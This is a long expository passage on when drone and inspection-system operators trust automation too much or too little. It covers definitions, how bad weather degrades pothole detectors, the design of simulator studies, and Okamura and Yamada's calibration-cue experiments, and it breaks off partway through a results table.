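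The better choice also depends on how common potholes are. On a well-kept road with 10 potholes in 1,000 pictures, the total would be about 3,480 by eye and 4,130 with the drone, given the same hit and false-alarm rates and the original costs. The drone's many false alarms outweigh its advantage in finding potholes. An operator who was right to rely on the drone on the damaged road would be wrong to rely on it here, even though neither the operator nor the drone had become better or worse at telling potholes from sound road.

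Okamura's extension changes only the inequality about the facts. It still takes pressing "Auto" to mean that the operator trusts the machine more than themselves. But a well-informed operator on the damaged road knows that she is more accurate than the drone and presses "Auto" anyway because she is worried about misses. Once utilities matter, her choice shows only that she expects a better overall result from the drone. An observer would have to ask her what she thinks of the drone's accuracy.

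Yes-or-no definitions also ignore the size of a mistake. If the operator is right 75% of the time and the drone 74%, pressing "Auto" means one fewer correct answer per 100 pictures. If the drone is right 50% of the time, it means 25 fewer. Both count equally as over-trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of research on AI advice and proposes measuring how much value people lose compared with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It divides this loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

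Their framework assumes that people see the AI's recommendation before deciding, but the distinction is also useful for delegation. For example, an operator might have ten checkpoints to inspect in good weather, where the drone is right 90% of the time, and ten in bad weather, where it is right 50% of the time. She is right 75% of the time in both conditions. She can expect 16.5 correct results if she uses the drone only in good weather, but 12.5 if she uses it only in bad weather. She uses the drone for half the checkpoints either way, so her manual rate alone would not reveal the problem.

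### Misuse, disuse, automation bias and complacency

The older terms "misuse" and "disuse" overlap with over-trust and under-trust. Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Dzindolet and colleagues define the terms more exactly, using a rational decision-maker who tries to maximise gains and minimise losses as the standard. Misuse is relying on the machine when such a person would not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when such a person would. By this standard, the operator who leaves the damaged road to the drone is not misusing it, even though a detector based on accuracy would classify her reliance as over-trust.

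Automation bias is one possible cause of misuse. Mosier and Skitka introduced the term to describe using a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means taking the machine's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for oneself. The shortcut often gives the right answer, so automation bias does not always lead to misuse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more broadly for a tendency to over-rely on automated systems. Mosier and Skitka's narrower sense fits a delegated inspection poorly, because the drone operator has to choose before seeing any answer from the machine.

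Whether people trust a detector too much or too little may depend a great deal on when they see its answer. In another of the soldier-spotting experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They were more likely to make a mistake when the detector was wrong (0.27) than when it was right (0.13), which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as more misuse than disuse. This is weak evidence of misuse, though, because anyone who gives a detector any weight will tend to make more mistakes when it is wrong. When students saw the detector's answer after giving their own, most refused to rely on it for their reward.

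Complacency concerns how people monitor a machine. Dzindolet and colleagues quote an earlier definition, "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". A drone operator who never looks at the picture beside the machine's result might be complacent, or might have sensibly decided that other work matters more. A general inclination to trust machines also doesn't always lead to poor monitoring. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation's reliability was constant. In it, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

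### A belief, a choice or an outcome

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour of the Driver?*, defines overtrust as wrongly concluding that a system is trustworthy, and overreliance as wrongly deciding to rely on it because of that conclusion. A driver might trust automatic emergency braking far too much without ever relying on it too much, because it acts only in the last few seconds before a crash, when the driver has nothing to gain by turning to something else. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is different, because relying on it lets the driver relax or think about the route.

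In Inagaki's terms, the simple definition describes overtrust. The choice-based definition is closer to overreliance, but it also covers people who don't overrate the machine, such as the operator who underrates his own skill or someone who knowingly picks the worse option.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models trust as the weight a person gives to an AI's stated probability, rather than as a belief about reliability. If the AI reports an 80% chance of a pothole, the odds are 4 to 1. A person with no other evidence who gives the report half its proper weight acts as if the odds were 2 to 1, or 67%. A person who gives it double weight acts as if they were 16 to 1, or 94%. This definition suits advice that includes a probability better than it suits a choice between "Auto" and "Manual".

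Many studies of AI advice judge people by the outcome instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more strictly, as abandoning a correct answer because the AI gave a wrong one. This definition requires the person to answer first, and it gives no information when the person and the AI agree.

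Outcomes are a poor test of a decision to delegate. In good weather, an operator who leaves 100 checkpoints to a 90% accurate drone accepts about ten wrong results. Judged by outcomes, she relied on the drone too much about ten times. But she couldn't have known in advance which pictures it would get wrong, and she would have made about 25 mistakes if she had checked all 100 by eye. Guo and colleagues point out that the same problem produces contradictions in research on advice. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet most of their mistakes may have come from accepting its wrong answers, which suggests they rely on it too much.

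For a drone operator, "over-trust" in Okamura and Yamada's sense is best understood as choosing "Auto" when manual inspection had better odds of success at the time. The remedy depends on the reason for that choice. An operator who overrates the drone needs better information about it, one who underrates their own skill needs feedback on their inspections, and one who presses "Auto" to meet a deadline may need more time.

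## Whether bad conditions hurt the machine more than the person

Pressing "Auto" in a storm counts as over-trust only if the operator would do better than the drone. Okamura and Yamada assumed that the operator would, because bad weather should lower the software's accuracy more than a person's. But the operator judges the same dark, blurred picture as the software, so the weather can make both less accurate.

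### What the premise requires

For the better choice to change from "Auto" to "Manual", the machine has to be more accurate than the person in good conditions and less accurate in bad ones. It isn't enough for the machine to lose more accuracy than the person. The difference has to be larger than the machine's original lead:

machine's loss − person's loss > machine's lead in good conditions

Before one of their drone experiments, Okamura and Yamada had 32 people inspect the pictures by eye. On average, people were right 83% of the time in simulated good weather and 79% in a simulated thunderstorm, which darkened and blurred the screen. The researchers set the drone's accuracy at 88% in good weather and 50% in the storm. The drone therefore lost 38 points and the people lost 4, which turned the drone's 5-point lead into a 29-point deficit, so switching to "Manual" in the storm was clearly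 right. Because the researchers measured only the people's accuracy, their check shows that people could cope with this storm, but not that real software would fail in it.

Suppose that at nightfall a drone's accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, and its operator's falls from 80% to 60%. The dark has hurt the drone more, but the drone is still more accurate, so the operator should keep pressing "Auto". But both would do badly, and it might be better to come back in daylight.

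### People and networks on distorted pictures

Okamura and Yamada based their assumption on an experiment in object recognition. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) distorted photographs in twelve ways and compared how well people and three neural networks sorted them into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. They did about as well as the networks when only the colours changed, and better with every other distortion. Their advantage was small for low-contrast pictures and larger for pictures that were blurred or covered in random noise.

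Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted pictures. These beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but did very poorly on others. For example, a network trained on pictures with scattered black and white pixels did no better than chance on pictures with noise in random shades of grey, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people. So people were better at handling unfamiliar distortions, not bad pictures in general.

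By 2025, the best networks had caught up with people. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blur and noise are no longer unfamiliar to networks trained on huge collections of web images, so they invented six stranger distortions, such as covering objects with stickers or lightening and darkening the picture in a checkerboard pattern. They tested 19 people and 58 models. The best model did about as well as the best person on three distortions and much better on the other three, including the checkerboard. People still beat every model at the highest level of one distortion, which broke the picture into bent vertical lines.

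People also outperformed most of the 58 models on two of the distortions, which matters because an inspection drone may not use one of the best models. People still do much better than AI systems on some tasks in *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can combine scattered details into a whole. Two people recognised 67% of 60 items, while three recent systems recognised between 18% and 30%. On another family of tasks in the benchmark, though, the best system scored 88% and the average person 71%. It is no longer safe to assume that people cope better with difficult pictures in general.

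### Defect detectors in bad conditions

Defect detectors often learn from a few thousand pictures or fewer, many of them taken in good light. Pictures taken in bad weather may therefore differ from their training data as much as noisy images differed from the training data of the 2018 networks.

Researchers at the University of Žilina in Slovakia trained pothole detectors on pictures taken in clear weather and tested them on the same stretch of road in rain, at sunset, in the evening and at night (*Computer Vision Based Pothole Detection under Challenging Conditions*, 2022). One detector's mean average precision for potholes and manhole covers fell from 0.75 in clear weather to 0.07 at night. Another scored 0.32 at night, so the choice of software made a large difference. In the rain, detectors often mistook reflections and drops on the windscreen for potholes.

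The skilled drivers and transport experts who marked these pictures by hand also often found potholes hard to recognise in bad light and weather. The study did not measure their accuracy, so it can't show whether they would have been more accurate than the detectors.

A detector that does best in clear weather may not do best in the dark. In the Žilina group's follow-up, *Comparison of CNN-Based Models for Pothole Detection in Real-World Adverse Conditions* (2023), the YOLO family of detectors did better than the R-CNN family in clear weather, rain and evening light. At night, the YOLO detectors lost 64.5 points on average and the R-CNN detectors lost 41.2, which put the R-CNN detectors ahead. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors used in vehicles. In one combination of fog and low light, the detector that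 scored best on clean pictures was the only one of three to fall below the required standard.

Blur can impair automated detection more than darkness does. Ghorbani, Gostar and colleagues (2026), in *RMR-P*, trained detectors on clear road pictures and tested them on artificially degraded copies. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision on two sets of pictures.

| Pictures | Clear | Low light | Motion blur | Out of focus |
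|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 0.652 | 0.517 | 0.140 | 0.154 |
| Potholes, cracks and manholes | 0.541 | 0.326 | 0.203 | 0.060 |

In the 2018 experiment, people's advantage was also larger with blur than with low contrast. Together, these results suggest that there is more reason to switch to manual inspection when a picture is blurred than when it is dim, although nobody inspected Ghorbani and colleagues' pictures by eye for comparison. Software can also partly offset blur; their restoration program raised the score for motion-blurred potholes from 0.140 to 0.427.

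Results from artificially degraded pictures depend heavily on how researchers degrade them. When Eje and colleagues first simulated dusk with a standard image-editing tool, one detector's score fell from 0.88 to 0.056. They blamed unrealistic effects and built a more physically accurate simulation, in which the same detector scored 0.855 at dusk.

Factory detectors can be as sensitive to changing conditions as those used to inspect roads, even though factories can control their lighting better. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested detectors that look for missing or wrongly combined parts. They darkened some of the test pictures, zoomed out on others and left the rest alone. They measured the chance that a detector gives a faulty item a higher anomaly score than a sound one, so 50% is no better than guessing. One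 of the strongest detectors fell from 97.7% to 68.1%, and another from 96.4% to 62.3%. A classifier that Efe and Temizel trained in a different way fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%, even though it wasn't trained on any darkened or zoomed-out pictures.

Some changes in lighting hardly matter. On MVTec AD 2, a benchmark of products photographed under several kinds of lighting, *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) found that overexposure changed one detector's scores by only about a point, and often improved them. *SuperAD* (2025) reports a much larger effect on the same benchmark, where another detector lost 51% of its score for locating defects when the lighting was mixed.

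Direct comparisons with human inspectors are rare, even in good conditions. In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely their software was to detect cracks of different lengths and compared this with existing estimates for human inspectors. The software did better on cracks shorter than 150 mm. However, the test used 239 pictures in which inspectors had already marked the length of the crack on the bridge, so it left out any cracks that people had missed, which may well have been harder to see.

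In one earlier case study that Kompanets and colleagues review, the software mistook most irregularities in concrete for cracks, but in another it found cracks that a human inspector had missed. Kompanets and colleagues know of no general method for modelling how lighting affects such software, so their results can't show when an inspector should take over as lighting worsens.

### Degraded pictures, unfamiliar defects and faulty sensors

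A machine's accuracy may fall because weather degrades the picture, because its training did not include a particular kind of defect or material, or because its sensor develops a fault. These problems affect the person differently.

When a picture is degraded, a person's chance of finding a defect depends on how much of it is still visible. *Renormaly* (2026), a study of factory detectors, distinguishes lost information from changes that only make a picture look different from the training pictures. For example, if a new lamp gives every part a yellow tint, a scratch may be as visible as before, and a person can ignore the tint. Software can also recover from this kind of change if someone adjusts it to the new pictures. But if the scratch has disappeared into shadow, neither the person nor the software can find it in that picture.

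An automated system may fail on an unfamiliar defect or material even when the picture is clear. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) describes a network that inspects used parts, which show many kinds of wear. The network may fail to classify a new pattern of wear as a defect, or may classify harmless roughness as one. An experienced inspector could have a real advantage, but only if they know how much wear is acceptable. A drone operator couldn't predict this problem from the weather, because a drone trained on asphalt might fail on concrete even on a sunny day.

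A faulty sensor, such as a camera with an out-of-focus lens or a loose mount, can produce a bad picture in any weather. The operator sees the same picture as the software but can often tell that something is wrong and ask for another. Switching to "Manual" without getting a new picture might help very little.

### Why the machine's confidence may stay high

Many detectors calculate a confidence score from the picture and report it with each result. This score can be high even when the result is wrong, so it may not fall when conditions get worse, though an operator might reasonably expect it to.

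A typical classifier gives each possible answer a raw score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose that it can answer only "sound" or "pothole", and that the raw scores are 4 and 1. The usual formula gives

confidence in "sound" = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 95%

A 95% confidence score for "sound" means that the picture fits "sound" much better than "pothole", according to what the classifier learned in training. It doesn't mean that the classifier is right about 95% of pictures like this one. If blur wipes out the edge of a pothole, the raw score for "pothole" may fall and confidence in "sound" may rise. A new kind of defect can have the same effect because it doesn't look like a pothole and the classifier has no "something else" category. If a faulty camera freezes and keeps sending an old picture of sound road, the classifier can confidently report no pothole at every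 checkpoint. Each report is correct for the old picture, but the road now in front of the camera may have a pothole.

Detectors that draw boxes around objects usually report only those whose confidence score exceeds a threshold. If a pothole scores below it, the operator sees no box and no low score. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a threshold for a road-scene detector on clear days, meant to keep missed objects to 20%. At night, the detector missed between 28% and 36%. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per picture.

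Other detectors learn what defect-free items look like and give a high anomaly score to anything different. They often have the opposite problem, because a change in lighting can look like a defect. In Efe and Temizel's tests, many darkened or zoomed-out pictures of defect-free items scored higher than half of the original pictures of defective items.

An AI system's own prediction of how well it will cope can also be unreliable. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested whether systems that answer questions about pictures could predict how far their accuracy would fall as conditions got worse. All 27 openly available systems predicted too small a drop as the number of objects in a picture grew, while many predicted too large a drop under some other conditions. For nearly every system, the average drop of the other systems was closer to its actual drop than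 its own prediction was. An operator may learn more from tests of comparable software in fog than from the confidence the drone reports.

### Sensors that outdo the eye

The argument so far applies to machines that use ordinary cameras. Laser scanners provide their own light and can detect potholes at night, according to both Žilina studies, although they cost more. Accelerometers don't depend on visibility, but they detect a pothole only when the vehicle hits it, by measuring the jolt. Infrared cameras can also work in the dark. *Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection* (2025), a review, lists a system that detected insulators in infrared pictures with 99% accuracy, though finding an insulator is easier than telling whether it is damaged.

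With such sensors, the better choice may change in the opposite direction. Suppose a laser system is right 80% of the time by day and by night, while an inspector using an ordinary camera is right 85% of the time by day and 55% at night. The inspector should do the work by day and leave it to the laser system at night. Someone who had learned to take over from a camera drone in the dark would be wrong to do the same here.

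### When to expect the better choice to change

An operator should expect to do better than the machine when the machine's lead in good conditions is small, its training didn't cover the new conditions, and a person can still see the defect. All three may hold in heavy rain, with a badly blurred picture, or on an unfamiliar road surface in perfect weather. Dusk alone is a weaker reason to switch to manual inspection. If the picture is almost black, the operator probably needs a better picture or a different sensor.

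The surest way to find out is to have the operator and the machine inspect the same pictures from the new conditions, then compare their answers with a careful check on site. Even a trial with 100 pictures would reveal a collapse in performance like that of Okamura and Yamada's simulated drone. It could not reliably detect a five-point difference, because chance alone can easily move an accuracy of 75% up or down by four points or more.

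## How simulator studies create changing conditions and measure reliance

Researchers can learn when an operator should take over from a machine by having both inspect the same pictures, but not whether the operator will do so in time. To study that, they have to change the machine's reliability at a chosen moment and know the right answer for every item. Neither is practical on a real road, so most of the evidence comes from simulators. The machine in a simulator is sometimes only a script. Seven of the 22 studies of AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI.

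### Choosing the machine's errors

The simplest way to make a simulated drone right half the time in bad weather is to decide at random whether each answer is correct. But over five checkpoints, about one participant in five would get a drone that was right at least four times, and would have little reason to distrust it. Researchers can avoid this by choosing in advance which checkpoints the drone gets wrong, so that every participant sees the same errors.

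A study's results may depend on which items the researchers chose. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five sets of skin lesions, and the AI system was more accurate on some sets than on others. The choice of set explained about 6% of the variation in people's trust ratings, but about 31% of the variation in the gap between those ratings and the system's measured performance. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read about the system beforehand. However, some of the 31% may result from how the gap is calculated. Someone who rates every system at 70% is perfectly calibrated on a set where the system is 70% accurate and 20 points off on a set where it is 90% accurate, without having noticed any difference.

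### When the machine gets worse

Researchers can make the simulated system's reliability drop once, change gradually, or alternate between good and bad periods. Their choice can affect how much the same person appears to over-trust the system.

Suppose an operator is right 75% of the time by eye, and knows it. She starts out correctly believing the drone is right 90% of the time. After each checkpoint, her estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the drone's current reliability, and she presses "Auto" whenever the estimate is above 75%. If the drone's reliability suddenly drops to 50%, her estimate falls to 86%, then 82%, and takes five checkpoints to get below 75%. If reliability instead falls by 2 points per checkpoint until it reaches 50%, she makes the wrong choice more often, but each wrong choice reduces her expected accuracy by less because the drone is at first only slightly worse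 than she is.

| Schedule | Checkpoints where "Manual" is better | Of these, she presses "Auto" at | Correct results she can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop, then 5 checkpoints | 5 | 5 (100%) | 1.25 |
| Sudden drop, then 20 checkpoints | 20 | 5 (25%) | 1.25 |
| Steady fall over 20 checkpoints | 13 | 8 (62%) | 0.64 |

When a system's reliability falls, a participant who adjusts her trust slowly looks poorly calibrated in a short session but fairly well calibrated in a long one, even though she learns at the same speed in both. If reliability rises instead, the same slowness leads her to trust the system too little.

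Alternating periods can give even stranger results. If the weather changes every five checkpoints, starting with bad weather, she inspects three of the five checkpoints by eye in the second bad period and four of the five in the good period that follows. She inspects more in the good period only because she reacts late to the change in weather.

An operator who can see the weather may switch as soon as the fog arrives. Alternating periods let researchers check whether people have learned to do this, because those who have should switch faster the second time. With a single drop, researchers cannot easily tell someone who has learned that fog is a problem from someone who has stopped trusting the drone.

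### What participants know

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, had 12 people supervise a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The system was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others. The researchers didn't tell participants these figures, but did say that each session used a different system. Before the first session, participants practised with a version that they knew was always right. This taught them the task without confusing them, but practising with a perfect system may lead people to expect too much of the next one.

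Telling people how reliable a machine is can help them distinguish good machines from bad ones. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was only 70% accurate while the other three were perfect. Students who knew nothing about the drones' accuracy trusted all four about equally. Those who knew each drone's accuracy and learned after every response whether they had been right gave the less accurate drone lower trust ratings. Because these students received both kinds of information, the experiment can't show which helped.

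Feedback after every item can hide a problem that would appear at work, where an inspector may learn about a missed pothole weeks later or not at all. Omitting feedback is more realistic but may leave participants with very little to learn from. In a study by Ventura and colleagues, participants never learned which of the AI's assessments were correct. The researchers expected people's calibration to improve over 15 cases but found no evidence that it did.

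### Time and money at stake

A time limit can force people to rely on the machine, as it does in Okamura and Yamada's simulator. Without time pressure, people could inspect everything by eye and would have little need for a drone.

Researchers often use money to give mistakes consequences. In another of Shaw's experiments, 30 people each received $50 and played a seven-minute air defence game alongside an automated partner. The participant and the partner each protected a zone, but the participant could also intervene in the partner's. In half of the design, participants could lose $10 if their score fell below a target, and in the other half they could lose $40. They intervened more when $40 was at risk. A study with little at stake may therefore find more reliance than the same people would show at work. Even $40 is a weak substitute for responsibility for an accident, since participants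 could not lose more than the researchers had given them.

### Questionnaires

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 30 ways to measure trust. Researchers most often used questions they had written themselves, which makes studies hard to compare. The most popular published questionnaire is the 12-item Checklist for Trust between People and Automation. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that it is less sensitive than some alternatives and that its scores tend to be too positive.

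A US Army study shows how hard it can be to produce a difference in questionnaire scores. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) wanted a reliable way to raise or lower trust in the Army's drone simulator, for later research on fatigue. Twenty-two trained drone operators each spent an hour searching for a target in a busy civilian area while confirming or rejecting an automated system's alerts about possible armoured vehicles. The system was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% for the other half. Neither the checklist nor a second trust questionnaire showed a significant difference between the groups.

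Operators with the better system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it rather than themselves when unsure. They may have noticed its accuracy even though their overall scores didn't show it. But with so many questions, differences on two of them can easily arise by chance.

The study is also weak evidence that accuracy doesn't affect trust. The researchers had planned for 34 operators, and with 11 in each group they could reliably detect only a very large effect. Everyone took part in the evening, most of them after a duty day of more than 12 hours. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators, but the analysis divided 22 people into six groups. Wilson and colleagues also recorded how operators used the system, which could have shown whether accuracy affected reliance, but they report no results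 for this.

### Trust sliders

An on-screen slider can show when trust changed during a session, if people use it, while a questionnaire at the end can't. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) asked 65 students to command a simulated robot arm on a space station. The arm picked up coloured blocks and placed them on a rack. One of its two programs always put the block in the right place, and the other got it wrong half the time. The program changed at random between rounds of four blocks, and its name appeared on the screen. Students could move a trust slider at any time.

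The students moved the slider for only 556 of 2,061 blocks, mostly for the last block in a round. When they did, their trust rose by an average of 16 points out of 100 with the accurate program and fell by an average of 15 with the other program, so their ratings followed performance. But the students could see which program was running. The experiment therefore shows that people form different opinions of two named machines, but it does not show that they notice when a machine gets worse without warning.

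Dekarske and colleagues also modelled when students moved the slider. At any given moment, students were about seven times as likely to move it after the arm had placed a block as before for the first three blocks in a round, and about ten times as likely for the last block. A drone operator who never learns whether a report was right sees no comparable outcome, and might leave an optional slider alone for the whole flight. Researchers could not then tell whether the operator's trust was steady or the operator was too busy to move the slider.

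Rindfuss and colleagues avoided this gap by pausing the task every 45 seconds for a trust rating, which gave them 2,304 ratings from 12 people. The ratings agreed fairly well with the 12-item checklist. But having to think about trust so often may make inspectors more suspicious, and so change the trust being measured.

### Choices, agreement and checking

The manual rate can be measured without questioning operators, because their button presses are part of the job. It records reliance accurately, but *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that people can make the same choice with very different levels of trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* criticises the common practice of testing trust by varying a machine's trustworthiness and counting how often people rely on it, because this measures trust and reliance in the same way.

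Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with ratings to help separate trust from influences such as workload. Ratings and behaviour don't always match. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability didn't correspond to how they used the aid.

In studies of advice, researchers often count how often people agree with the machine. This can be very misleading. Suppose that an inspector is right 75% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, they will give the same answer 70% of the time even if the inspector never looks at the machine's answer:

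0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

To tell whether advice had any effect, researchers need to know what people would have answered without it. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Researchers can then calculate how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. This method doesn't work for the drone operator, who chooses between "Auto" and "Manual" before there is any answer to agree with. Asking people to answer first may also make them more reluctant to accept the machine's answer.

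How often people check a machine's work is another useful sign of how much they rely on it. Shaw's students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before accepting a drone's label, and Rindfuss and colleagues' participants could open a screen with the satellite data. People tend to check a machine more when they distrust it, but Kohn and colleagues warn that people may also check because they have nothing else to do. People check less when checking takes time, and some experimenters add a delay of 30 seconds. Checking rates are hard to compare between studies with different delays.

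### Physiological signals

Sensors could in principle track trust without interrupting anyone. Eye tracking is the best established method, because people look more often at a machine they don't trust. Kohn and colleagues are more cautious about heart rate and sweating, which also respond to stress and effort, and about brain activity, which researchers have only begun to use to measure trust in machines.

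Rindfuss and colleagues combined all of these. Their participants wore sensors for brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, sweating and eye movements. The researchers added information about button presses and personality, then built a statistical model to predict the trust ratings. On trials not used to build it, the model accounted for about 64% of the variation in ratings, with a typical error of 13 points on a 100-point scale.

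The model's success may come partly from learning each person's usual level of trust, because it was always trained on the other five trials from the same person and session, and some people gave steadily high or low ratings throughout. It did worse when the researchers left a person out of the training data completely, and when a person's trust changed sharply, which is when a warning system would most need accurate predictions. Before using such a model, an employer would have to collect ratings from each inspector and persuade them to wear the equipment.

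### Why a reliance rate is not enough

None of these measures shows by itself whether someone relies on the machine too much. Suppose participants choose "Manual" at 60% of checkpoints in bad weather. If they are right 75% of the time by eye and the drone is right 50% of the time, they should have chosen "Manual" every time, and the 40% of choices where they relied on the drone were over-trust. If the weather has reduced their accuracy to 60% and the drone is still right 65% of the time, they should never have chosen "Manual", and the 60% of choices where they did were under-trust.

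Researchers therefore need to measure people's unaided accuracy under the same conditions. An average for the whole group may not be enough. If people are right 75% of the time on average and the drone 70%, a participant who is right only 65% of the time should still press "Auto". But measuring each person's accuracy takes a lot of pictures. With only 20, the score of someone who is right 75% of the time typically varies by about 10 points in either direction by chance.

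The costs matter too, as Shaw's air defence game shows. Participants earned 30 points for destroying a red enemy in the partner's zone, but 50 if the partner destroyed it. They lost 30 if it got through. Let p be the partner's chance of destroying it. If a participant was certain to succeed and lost nothing by leaving their own zone, intervening was better when

50p − 30(1 − p) < 30, which means p < 0.75

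Shaw suggests that people with $40 at stake may have relied on the partner too little, because they intervened more without scoring significantly higher. But more intervention was reasonable if the partner's chance of success was below 75%. Shaw also reports that fewer enemies got through when the stakes were high. This could have happened without significantly higher scores because the game awarded fewer points for enemies that participants destroyed in the partner's zone.

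### How simulators differ from real inspection

Most participants aren't inspectors. In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, they were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. They may have less skill than inspectors, less confidence in their skill, and less reason to care about the result. Ventura and colleagues offered a £1.50 bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy. This rewards attention, but the stakes are far lower than when a missed melanoma could harm a patient.

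Sessions are also short. Okamura and Yamada's route takes less than nine minutes, while an inspector may use the same software for years and gradually stop checking it. Rindfuss and colleagues brought people back on four days, but told them each time that the system was new, so nobody had long experience with any one system.

People who leave a study early can distort its results. Suppose 100 people start each of two versions of an online experiment, one with warnings and one without. In each version, 30 people always press "Auto" and the other 70 choose "Manual" half the time, so 35% of choices are manual. If the warnings annoy 20 of the people who always press "Auto" into quitting, 44% of choices among those who remain are manual. The warnings would seem to work even though they hadn't changed anyone's choices. Excluding people for poor performance can have a similar effect, as when Jieun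 Lee had to drop participants whose simulated pasteurization plants had crashed.

Finally, defects are usually far more common in experiments than at work. Okamura and Yamada put a pothole in 30% of their pictures. A drone that finds only half of them misses 15 in every 100 pictures, so an attentive operator has many chances to notice. If only one picture in 100 shows a pothole, the same drone misses one in every 200 pictures. It could miss every pothole and still be 99% accurate, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% would have to come almost entirely from false alarms. An operator would probably notice false alarms all over a sound road. Experiments with frequent defects are much less useful for estimating how long an operator would take to notice that a drone had stopped finding rare ones.

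## The drone experiments on road inspection in changing weather

In 2020, Okamura and Yamada used their drone simulator to study whether people notice when an inspection system gets worse, and whether a prompt helps those who don't. Two experiments were on pothole inspection, one with a single storm and the other with weather that changed twice. A third was about steering the drone. In all three, a display continuously showed how reliable the machine was, and some participants also got a prompt when their choices looked unwise.

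### One storm and four cues

For the experiment with a single storm, Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people aged 20 to 69 through a crowdsourcing company. The route had 30 checkpoints, ten of them with a pothole, and participants had to inspect any 22. They steered the drone with two cursor keys. The instructions said that the drone's reliability was very high but could vary with the weather and sunlight.

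After three practice checkpoints, the main flight began in good weather, with the drone right 90% of the time. Just after the sixth checkpoint, thunder began, the view became dark and foggy, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. Participants had already been warned that weather mattered, and the reliability shown on their display fell too.

The simulator assigned people at random to five groups. One group had only the display. Each of the others also had one kind of calibration cue:

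- a red warning triangle
- a tone that fell from 400 to 250 Hz
- a cartoon drone with an unhappy face
- a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea"

A cue appeared just after the participant pressed "Auto", so it could affect only later choices. None of the cues mentioned the storm or the drone's accuracy.

### When the software shows a cue

The software counts a choice as unwise if the participant presses "Auto" when manual inspection has the better odds. It shows a cue only if the current choice and at least one of the previous two were unwise, so a single unwise choice does not trigger a cue. The table follows an invented participant through the start of the storm.

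| Checkpoint | Choice | Cue? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Auto | No | The previous two choices were in good weather |
| 8 | Manual | No | The choice is right |
| 9 | Auto | Yes | "Auto" at 7 was also unwise |
| 10 | Auto | Yes | "Auto" at 9 was also unwise |
| 11 | Manual | No | The choice is right |
| 12 | Manual | No | The choice is right |
| 13 | Auto | No | The previous two choices were right |

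By this rule, someone who pressed "Auto" at checkpoints 7 and 8 should get a cue at 8. But Okamura and Yamada write that no cues appeared from checkpoint 7 to 9, although their table of cue rates begins at checkpoint 9. Most likely, the first cues appeared after the choice at checkpoint 9 and could first affect the choice at checkpoint 10. This would fit the analysis, which compares checkpoints 1 to 6 with checkpoints 10 to 15.

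In this experiment, the software applied the rule by assuming that everyone was worse than the drone in good weather and better in the storm, rather than by assessing each person's ability. It therefore counted every choice of "Auto" in the storm as unwise. This was a safe assumption for most people, since participants who inspected by eye in the storm were right 86% of the time.

The rule also lets people rely on a poor machine fairly often. Someone who presses "Auto" at every third checkpoint never sees a cue and has a manual rate of 0.67.

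### What people did in the storm

Of the 194 people, 116 inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time, and Okamura and Yamada analysed only those. The table gives their results. The last column is not from the study. It shows the accuracy to expect if people were right 86% of the time when they pressed "Manual" and the drone was right 50% of the time when they pressed "Auto":

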